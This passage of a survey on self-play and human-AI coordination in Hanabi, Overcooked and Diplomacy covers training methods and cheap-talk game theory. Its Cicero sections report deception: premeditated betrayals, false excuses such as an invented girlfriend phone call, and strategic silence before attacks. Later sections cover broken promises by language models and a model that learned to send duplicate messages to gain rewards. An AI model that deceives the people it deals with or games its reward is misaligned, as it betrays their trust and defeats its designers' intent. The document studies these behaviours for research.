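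The human-started agent's 36.3% shows that the learning method can do very well among humanlike players if training starts near their conventions. Later Diplomacy programs went further by penalising departures from a model of human play. All of these seven-player results come from games between programs. Self-play has succeeded in some other games with more than two players. Pluribus won at six-player poker, and a program that learned without human data has played the hidden-role game Avalon successfully with people.

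### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for up to 25 points, and the game ends early if they play three wrong cards. A player can spend a token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Because hints are scarce, good partners infer more from each hint than its literal meaning.

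Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents from scratch with a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play its second. Language models that negotiate with copies of themselves can also invent private signals, which can pull their messages away from ordinary English.

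Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with a self-play agent. The pairs averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of the games ended with a third wrong card. The researchers had chosen this agent, which came from an improved version of the method, for its compatibility. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents from other runs. A good cross-play score therefore does not guarantee success with people, because agents that share a training method and network design can be compatible for reasons that do not extend to a human partner.

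Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for every soup they deliver. They compared self-play agents with agents that had trained alongside a network that imitated people. The network had learned from half of the roughly 16 human games recorded in each kitchen. Sixty people recruited online each played five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents that had trained with the imitation network did better in three kitchens and about as well in the other two, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Agents from a population that had trained together, with no human data, did no better than ordinary self-play agents.

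In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if traffic would flow in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Human partners learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why self-play agents did less badly with people than with a network that imitated people. A respectable team score may therefore depend heavily on the person adapting to the agent.

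Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their result. The imitation network played somewhat erratically, so training with it may have helped the agent by exposing it to more situations, whether or not the network resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work on varied partners supported the idea more than they expected.

### Training without private codes

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes whom the agent practises with. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected reward when the policy fills both seats. Other-Play maximises

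E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine 1-point levers. An agent that always pulls a particular one now matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, so the agent learns to pull it.

In Hanabi, the relabelling swaps the colours of the cards. A private code in which "red" means "play your newest card" stops working, because the partner may see red as blue. With this change, the Simplified Action Decoder's cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and the score of a version that also learned to predict which cards were playable rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Agents playing with copies of themselves still scored near 24, so they lost almost nothing by giving up their colour codes.

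The 20 club members also played with an Other-Play agent and averaged 15.75 points instead of 9.15. Other-Play did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck, tied in two and did worse in three. This was a small test with casual players, and 45% of the Other-Play games still ended with a third wrong card.

Other-Play can only remove codes that depend on a symmetry its designers have specified. An agent may still learn that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", because swapping the colours doesn't change that rule. Several policies may also be equally good under Other-Play but incompatible with one another. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a shared rule for breaking such ties, which works only if the designers of both agents adopt it.

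People do not necessarily enjoy playing with an agent trained only with itself. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a bot with hand-written rules. The participants did not know which was which. Their scores with the two did not differ significantly, but they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and preferred it as a partner. One participant complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The three participants who reached 24 points with Other-Play still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

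Experienced players liked the Other-Play agent least. They usually agree on conventions before a game and expect a partner to recognise them, whereas Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who have also avoided arbitrary conventions.

Off-belief learning aims to prevent private codes by restricting what an agent may infer from its partner's moves. At the first level, the agent interprets past moves as though the partner had chosen them at random. If the partner hints that two cards are blue, the agent learns only that they are blue. It still chooses its moves to score as highly as possible given that information. At the second level, it interprets moves as though a first-level player had made them, and so on. Separate training runs all build on the same literal interpretation of moves, so they tend to arrive at compatible strategies.

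Off-belief learning shares a weakness with Other-Play. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that an agent that has learned to avoid arbitrary conventions will struggle with partners who use them. Many human teams rely on such conventions.

### Training with many different partners

Fictitious Co-Play lets partners keep their conventions and trains an agent to work with many of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately through self-play. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. This gave them partners with different conventions and levels of skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection. This second stage is fixed-opponent training with partners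 instead of opponents, and the new agent has to adapt to them because they don't change.

Strouse and colleagues tested the agent with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with various partners. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model of humans. It used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. When the agent was trained without half-trained and untrained partners, deliveries alongside a network that imitated human play fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

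This is good evidence that varied practice can replace some human data, but weaker evidence that human data adds little, because the rival agent's model of humans was based on half of a dataset that had only five recorded games per kitchen.

The training partners also have to represent the kinds of people the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every reward-maximising partner learns to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners ruins the person's plan. Training partners from more random seeds would not solve this, because they would all still maximise the same reward.

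Random variation may also produce too few different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method, CoMeDi, that trains partners to be incompatible with one another and then trains an agent to work with them all. In a user study in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only method to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

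### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent Overcooked agents train with other kinds of variety or adapt during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that learns a range of partner strategies, works out which one its current partner resembles and adjusts its play to match. It did better than earlier methods, including in tests with people, though it adapts to new partners only if their strategies resemble those it has learned. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create variety by blocking certain situations in training, so that agents must learn to work with partners who play imperfectly. They also report strong results with human partners.

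Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent in many kitchens, so that it could not rely on habits that work in only one kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this with training on varied partners. The resulting agent coordinated better than agents trained with earlier methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, in an evaluation that included games with 73 people in two kitchens.

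In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would play it well with strangers. The models could test each program only with copies of itself, and they revised it between tests. The finished program played without further help from the model.

Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game, includes kitchens where partners have to form a convention while they play. In one of these kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored 194 when paired with themselves and −30 when paired with agents from other training runs. Across runs, Other-Play agents scored −11 and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 23. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with themselves and 218 across runs. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

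The models that wrote these programs were pretrained on human text, so the programs do not show that learning from scratch has solved the problem. Independent runs of one model share that background, much as two friends in New York share theirs. But recall of published solutions probably does not fully explain the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method tested in them, and the coding agents also did well in two new kitchens.

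The model's objective also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score in self-play rather than the best play with strangers, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between their self-play scores and their scores with strangers. Greater ability made the models better at whichever task they were given, including inventing private conventions.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used three bots as test partners to stand in for people. Two were trained on human games. The third, Will-Hanabi, follows the H-group conventions, a written system popular with human players.

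| Agent | Human data | With itself | Across runs | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | None | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | Pretraining on human text | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the H-group conventions | Pretraining, written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
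| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | Pretraining, written conventions | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Compatibility across training runs does not guarantee compatibility with human conventions. Agents trained with off-belief learning score almost as well with a partner from another run, but their scores collapse with a partner who follows a human system. A written description of that system helps far more with Will-Hanabi than any of the methods that avoid conventions, although it slightly lowers Claude Fable 5.1's score with the bots trained on human games.

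The agent in the last row is a neural network that learns through self-play but is penalized when its moves differ from those of the language model's program. The network becomes skilled through self-play, but its conventions come from the program and thus from the human description. Paired with Will-Hanabi, the network scores higher than two copies of Will-Hanabi do together (21.1). Chirra and colleagues tested none of these agents with live human partners, and the comparison with SmartBot suggests that people would judge them on more than the score.

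## Adding human data: Diplodocus, Cicero and the dispute over Cicero's honesty

In 2022, Meta introduced two Diplomacy programs that also learned through self-play with a penalty for straying from a reference, in this case a model of how people play. Diplodocus plays the version of the game without messages, while Cicero plays the full game and negotiates with people in English. Cicero is the most prominent program to combine self-play with conversation, and its honesty is still disputed.

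### Reward minus a penalty for straying

A network that only imitates people tends to play worse than the people it learned from. If self-play starts from such a network and then maximises reward alone, the program gets stronger but drifts away from human play. A method called piKL addresses both problems by keeping the imitation network in the objective. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it, each player looks for the policy π that maximises

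u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected reward, given how the others play. The anchor policy τ is the imitation network, which stays frozen, and λ sets the price of departing from it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

The divergence is zero when the player's policy exactly matches the model of human play, and it grows as the player gives more probability to actions that people rarely choose. DeepNash's penalty in Stratego has the same form, but it compares the policy with an earlier version of itself.

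Let Q(a) be the average reward of action a against the other players. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity

Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a))

must therefore be the same for every action, and solving for π gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ)

piKL approaches this policy by simulating the same turn many times while all the players adjust to one another. In early rounds, an extra term keeps the probabilities closer together, but it shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate.

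Suppose a player has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and people choose the better one 10% of the time. The formula multiplies these human odds of 1 to 9 by exp(1/λ).

| λ | exp(1/λ) | How often the player chooses the better action |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | About 1 | 10%, as people do |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |

At λ = 1, always choosing the better action would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3, for a total of −1.3. Copying people exactly would earn 0.1. Choosing the better action 23% of the time earns about 0.16, the most any policy can get.

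The formula also shows how an anchor helps with conventions. When two actions have equal value, their exponential factors cancel, and the player chooses between them in the same proportions as people do. An agent trained from scratch settles such ties by chance, which is why agents from two DORA runs could not cooperate.

### Diplodocus against 62 people

A single value of λ is a poor fit for both predicting people, which requires a high value, and winning, which requires a low one. Diplodocus separates the two with an extension called DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"). When it plans a turn, it draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which treats some players as sticking closely to human habits and others as more calculating. It then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it stays closer to human openings.

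Suppose one set of orders would raise a player's expected share of the points by one percentage point over an alternative. At λ = 0.1, the player's odds of choosing those orders over the alternative are about 1.1 times a person's odds. At λ = 0.0001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, so Diplodocus will take the improvement even if people almost never would.

Diplodocus trained against itself in the same cycle as DORA, with DiL-piKL in place of regret matching. Its human data was the record of human games used to build the anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions, High and Low, which differed in how closely training kept them to the anchor. They also tested DORA and BRBot, an agent that learned a best response to the model of human play.

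The tournament consisted of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Each program played 50 games. An equal share of the points would again have been 14.3%. The ranking adjusts for opponents' strength and covers the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

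| Program | Trained against | Human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Itself | Imitation of human play, as an anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Itself | Imitation of human play, as an anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | A model of humans | Imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Itself | None | 13% | 32 |

The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. The standard errors were about four points for the programs and six for that player, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than either the best people or BRBot. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA was 14 points, with a standard error of about five, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

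In a separate test among assorted programs, the two Diplodocus versions averaged 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot. One likely reason is that BRBot learned to rely on blunders that the imitation network makes but real people would avoid. An agent that started self-play from human networks but then trained without an anchor drifted away from human play and averaged only 15%.

Diplodocus may also have misled people without using words. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. Zijlstra was playing Austria when Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. Diplodocus then repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately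 launched a crippling attack.

This would be deception if Diplodocus had learned to make friendly moves because they left partners exposed, but one player's memory of one game cannot show that. Diplodocus works out its orders again every turn, so it may have made the friendly moves because people in its position often do, and attacked later because it had found an opening.

### How Cicero turns a plan into a message

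Cicero has to choose orders, decide what to propose to each of the other players and write those proposals in English. It divides this work among several models, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, December 2022).

The dialogue model, which writes the messages, began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), pretrained on text from the internet. Meta trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy.net. At that point it could write messages like a human player's, but they had no connection to what Cicero was going to do.

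To create that connection, the researchers labelled every human message with inferred intentions, meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if their conversation ended there. The orders players actually gave were a poor guide because people lie and change their plans, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, using only cases in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful. The dialogue model then learned to write each message from its labels.

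During a game, Cicero supplies the intentions itself. For its own side, it uses the orders it currently plans to give this turn. For the recipient, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly give. It takes the intentions for later turns from a model of human play rather than its own plans.

The planning module uses forms of piKL in which the anchor depends on the conversation as well as the board. If England agrees to end a fight, for example, the predicted chance that England will withdraw goes up. Once Cicero has predicted everyone else's orders, it chooses the orders a that maximise

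u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

where τ(a) is the chance that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. Cicero uses a smaller λ here (0.003) than it uses to predict the others, so it has more freedom to depart from what its own messages would suggest. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it gives the last orders it computed.

Finally, Cicero filters its messages. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and they caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter looks for messages that don't match the intentions, and it caught 65% of those. A third estimates how each possible message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks any that would leave Cicero worse off. It was meant to stop Cicero from telling its victims about an attack.

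| Part of Cicero | What it learned from | Role of self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Internet text, then human Diplomacy messages | None |
| Model that infers intentions | Human games, limited to cases judged truthful | None |
| Planning networks | Games between copies, anchored to human play | Main method of training, without messages |
| Filters for nonsense and mismatches | Human messages and examples of faulty ones | None |
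| Filter for costly messages | Uses the planning networks | Indirect |

The copies exchanged no messages in self-play because simulating their conversations would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. The researchers relied on the anchor instead. People in the recorded games had talked before they moved, so their combined orders reflected the agreements they had made. This shortcut worked for planning, but it gave Cicero no practice at making promises or getting them believed.

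Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, without telling the other players it was a program. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. No player appeared from their messages during the games to suspect a program, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which gave them little time to notice odd messages.

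### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One member of the team went further and said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Deception* that AI systems have learned to deceive. As part of that argument, they went through the game transcripts and found several cases that contradict the team's description.

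In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the promise to England after the plan with Germany, so a change of mind cannot explain it. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

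Cicero's design allows all of this. Its messages are tied only to the orders it intends to give this turn, as they stand when it writes. Promises about later turns depend on what a person might do, and Cicero doesn't have to keep them when it plans again. The filter for mismatches also missed about a third of them in testing.

Park and colleagues mention that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" part of the data, but that restriction applied to the model that inferred intentions. The dialogue model learned from human players' messages in general, many of which were presumably false. The message about the girlfriend was unrelated to any orders, and Cicero most likely produced it because people write such things when they have been away.

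A natural defence of Cicero is that betrayal is part of Diplomacy. Players know that promises aren't binding, so a broken promise can deceive them without manipulating them, as a bluff can in poker. Cicero's opponents had not agreed to play against a machine, but that objection is to how Meta ran the test rather than to how Cicero played.

The defence is a valid response to the charge that Cicero wronged its opponents. It does not support the claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab, because that claim is about how Cicero behaves, regardless of what the rules allow. The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" is harder to judge, because it depends on how often Cicero misled people, and a few striking transcripts are not enough to establish that.

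Zijlstra describes a quieter form of deception in his account for Dharna and colleagues. When Cicero planned to attack an ally or do something else the ally would dislike, it often stopped writing. This happened because its possible messages were honest about the plan, and the filter for messages that could hurt its play rejected them all. On the next turn, if it still aimed to cooperate, it would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. The excuse was false, and Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned it from people who write this after a silence. It worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player.

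Zijlstra also says that Meta had a strategic reason for making Cicero mostly honest, since each lie makes a player less likely to be trusted later. Results from DeepMind suggest that the advantage of honesty depends on how other players react. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplomacy agents that could agree on joint plans. Agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over the rest, but a much smaller one when the others were inclined to punish them for it. Cicero could not have learned this itself, because it did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the course of a game.

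### Two dozen games that measured lies and persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games to measure how often people and Cicero deceived and persuaded one another. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The participants knew they would be playing with a program.

Human players marked each message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. Cicero could not mark its own messages, so the researchers also measured broken commitments, which they could do for both humans and Cicero. A language-processing program translated the messages into Diplomacy orders. A player counted as breaking a commitment if they promised a move and then left it out of their final orders.

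To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded what each player planned to do before anyone spoke. People entered their intended orders at the start of each turn, and the researchers read Cicero's from its internal intentions. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Share that broke a commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
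|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By this measure, people deceived more than Cicero did and were about twice as good at persuading other people. They admitted to lying in 273 messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 messages to one another (about 2%). Yet they suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages and other people in 7.1% of theirs. They caught only five of the lies that other people told them.

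The figures for broken commitments are unreliable. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the cases that their detector flagged were real, and the detector missed 29% of the real ones. The comparison between people and Cicero is fair only if the detector made mistakes equally often with both. The detector also works one move at a time, so it overlooks promises of alliance, which are close to what Cicero broke in the cases that Park and colleagues describe. It also cannot count the silences that Zijlstra noticed. Cicero may well have broken fewer specific promises than people did and still have misled them in ways that this study did not measure.

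Cicero's weak persuasion also has more than one possible explanation. Participants became quite good at telling which players were programs, and they may have resisted those players' suggestions. Cicero's messages may have been more persuasive in the league games, where nobody had been told about it.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally strong. To find out how much talking contributed to Cicero's strength, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 more games with Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent ordinary English in 60 games, only messages about specific moves in another 60, and messages picked at random from old games in the remaining 60.

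The restrictions made little difference. The best of the three conditions, messages about moves only, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's success therefore seems to come mainly from its choice of orders, although the experiment can't show how much its messages helped in games with people. Copies of Cicero share a model of human play, so they may need to say less to one another. They were also harder to persuade than people.

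### Where Cicero's deceptions came from

Cicero is weak evidence that self-play teaches lying, though it is often the first example in discussions of machines that learn to deceive. Its copies never talked to each other during self-play, so self-play could not have rewarded a false statement. The made-up excuses most likely came from human messages in its training data. The broken promises came from a planner that could change the plan after the dialogue model had made a promise.

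Self-play helped determine when Cicero misled people. The planning networks learned the value of different positions from games between copies of the agent, and Cicero used those estimates to judge when attacking an ally would benefit it. The filter that kept Cicero quiet before an attack used the same estimates. People designed that filter to look for messages that served Cicero's interests, whether or not they would leave the listener with a false belief.

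Cicero therefore shows a risk that doesn't depend on learning to lie. When one part of a system imitates people and another picks whatever leads to a good result, together they can mislead a listener even if the developers try to make each message honest. Whether self-play would produce new lies is a separate question, and testing it requires copies of a system that talk to each other and receive rewards based on how the conversation turns out.

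Cicero and Diplodocus offer better evidence about cooperation. In games with people, DORA, which learned without human data, scored slightly less than an equal share, while Cicero and Diplodocus, which were anchored to human play, scored far more. Self-play can prepare an agent for a social game with people if the agent stays close to human conventions while it learns.

### General-purpose language models at the Diplomacy table

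Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models that had no special training for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 did best, and larger models generally scored higher. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would play.

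Duffy and colleagues also used another language model to identify promises and check whether the next orders kept them, in eight games for each of four models. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. These rates can't be compared with those in the 24 Cicero games, because those were shares of all messages rather than of promises.

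Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. All four models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit, and untrained models often got support orders wrong. The figures don't distinguish promises that failed because the model wrote an invalid order from promises it never intended to keep.

In a staged test, Duffy and colleagues told models to win over hostile players using a particular method. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best argument, honest or dishonest, and changed the listeners' attitudes much more. The listeners were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and the speakers lied because the researchers had told them to.

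Negotiating did not always help. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 finished with far fewer supply centres when negotiation was switched on, while DeepSeek-R1's results did not fall significantly. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues asked three smaller models to reply to messages from 1,000 points in human games. The models used a different mix of tactics from people. For example, they offered less reassurance. Further training on messages from successful human players narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not test whether this training helped the models win.

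In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, Qwen3-235B, as it learned to play the full game of Diplomacy through reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for most messages it sent. It learned to send duplicate messages, which earned it more message rewards, and also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

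Another language model, given summaries of the training games, generated the hypothesis that the player had become more deceptive over time. To test such hypotheses, Yan and colleagues showed people pairs of excerpts and asked which came from later in training. People told to look for increasing deception were right only 25% of the time, 23 percentage points less often than without the hint. The answers were too few and the excerpts too short to rule out an increase in deception, but the test does not support one. Even a real increase would not be evidence about self-play, because Yan and colleagues do not specify whether the model's opponents were copies of itself.

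## What game theory predicts about talk between self-trained agents

The work on Cicero left open what happens when two copies of an agent talk to each other in training and each receives its own reward. Game theorists had worked out much of the answer for idealised players by the early 1980s. In their basic model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then acts. If the message is cheap talk, it can affect the players' payoffs only by changing what the receiver does.

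### Why pure opponents have nothing to tell each other

Suppose a sender sees how a coin has landed and a receiver has to guess. The sender pays the receiver a dollar for a right guess and collects a dollar for a wrong one. Before the guess, the sender says "heads" or "tails".

If the sender tells the truth 70% of the time, the receiver should believe every message, and wins an average of 40 cents a round. If the sender lies 70% of the time, the receiver should guess the opposite of what it hears, and wins the same amount, because the messages reveal just as much about the coin. To break even, the sender has to choose messages that are unrelated to the coin.

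The same reasoning covers every two-player zero-sum game of this kind. Let v be the most the receiver can earn on average without any message. At equilibrium, the receiver earns at least v because it can ignore what it hears, and at most v because the sender can send the same message whatever it has seen. The receiver therefore earns exactly v, so talk changes neither player's average payoff.

A poker bet can mislead at equilibrium because, unlike cheap talk, it puts chips at risk and can win more of them. Players therefore bet their strong hands too, which makes their bluffs harder to detect. Just saying "I have a king" would achieve nothing, partly because there are only two players. In Diplomacy, two players can both gain from talking if a third loses.

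### The job applicant

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that has to give Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco considers the two equally likely. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her.

Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say "my ability is high" in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from this and gives her the undemanding job, which is the better choice on average. Both sides can lose as a result. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, a highly able Sally gets 0 instead of 2 because she cannot show that she is telling the truth, and Rayco averages 1.5 instead of 2. In general, cheap talk can carry information only if senders who know different things want the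 receiver to do different things (Sobel, 2007, *Signaling Games*).

Talk can fail even when interests agree completely. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to make her messages depend on what she knows, and if they don't, he has no reason to listen. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. People who share a language rarely end up in one. Farrell and Rabin observe that they start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

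Two networks with random weights have no usual meanings to start from. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that if training leaves them with a useless channel, the training has converged, but to the wrong equilibrium. A better optimiser would not help. The agents need some way to settle on a shared code, much as the strangers in the lever game needed a way to settle on a lever.

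### How much a biased adviser can say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a sender passes to a receiver when their interests partly agree. In the standard example, a state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender knows θ and the receiver chooses a number a. The receiver loses (a − θ)² and the sender loses (a − θ − b)², so the sender always wants a number higher than the receiver does by b, the sender's bias. The sender might be an official who wants to spend a little more on every public project than the minister does.

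Exact reports cannot survive. If the receiver took them at face value, the sender would add b to each one. If the receiver then subtracted b, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Vague reports can survive. Suppose the sender has two messages, "low" for states below a cut-off t and "high" for states above it. The receiver responds with the middle of the range it has heard about, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A sender whose state is exactly t must find these two responses equally good, so its ideal number, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

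t + b = ½ · [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

This gives t = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender whose state is 0.2 would like the receiver to choose 0.3. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but its only way to exaggerate is to say "high", and the receiver would then choose 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. So it truthfully says "low".

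With more messages, the same condition makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. Three ranges at a bias of 0.1 would have widths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small x is. In general, N messages are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

The table shows what this allows. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the receiver's choice and the true state.

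| Sender's bias b | Most messages that can carry different meanings | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.29 |

Vagueness hurts the sender too. At a bias of 0.1, the sender's average loss is about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting the exact state, the receiver would match the state and the sender would lose only b², or 0.01. It cannot do this with cheap talk, because the receiver knows the sender would be tempted to exaggerate.

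### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) assume the sender can commit. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, the judge knows what it involves, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result truthfully.

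An investigation that always found the truth would produce convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is one that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

| | Report: "guilty" | Report: "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the report is "guilty", the judge correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided judge does what the prosecutor wants, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor wins 60 convictions out of 100, even though the judge knows that only 30 of the defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

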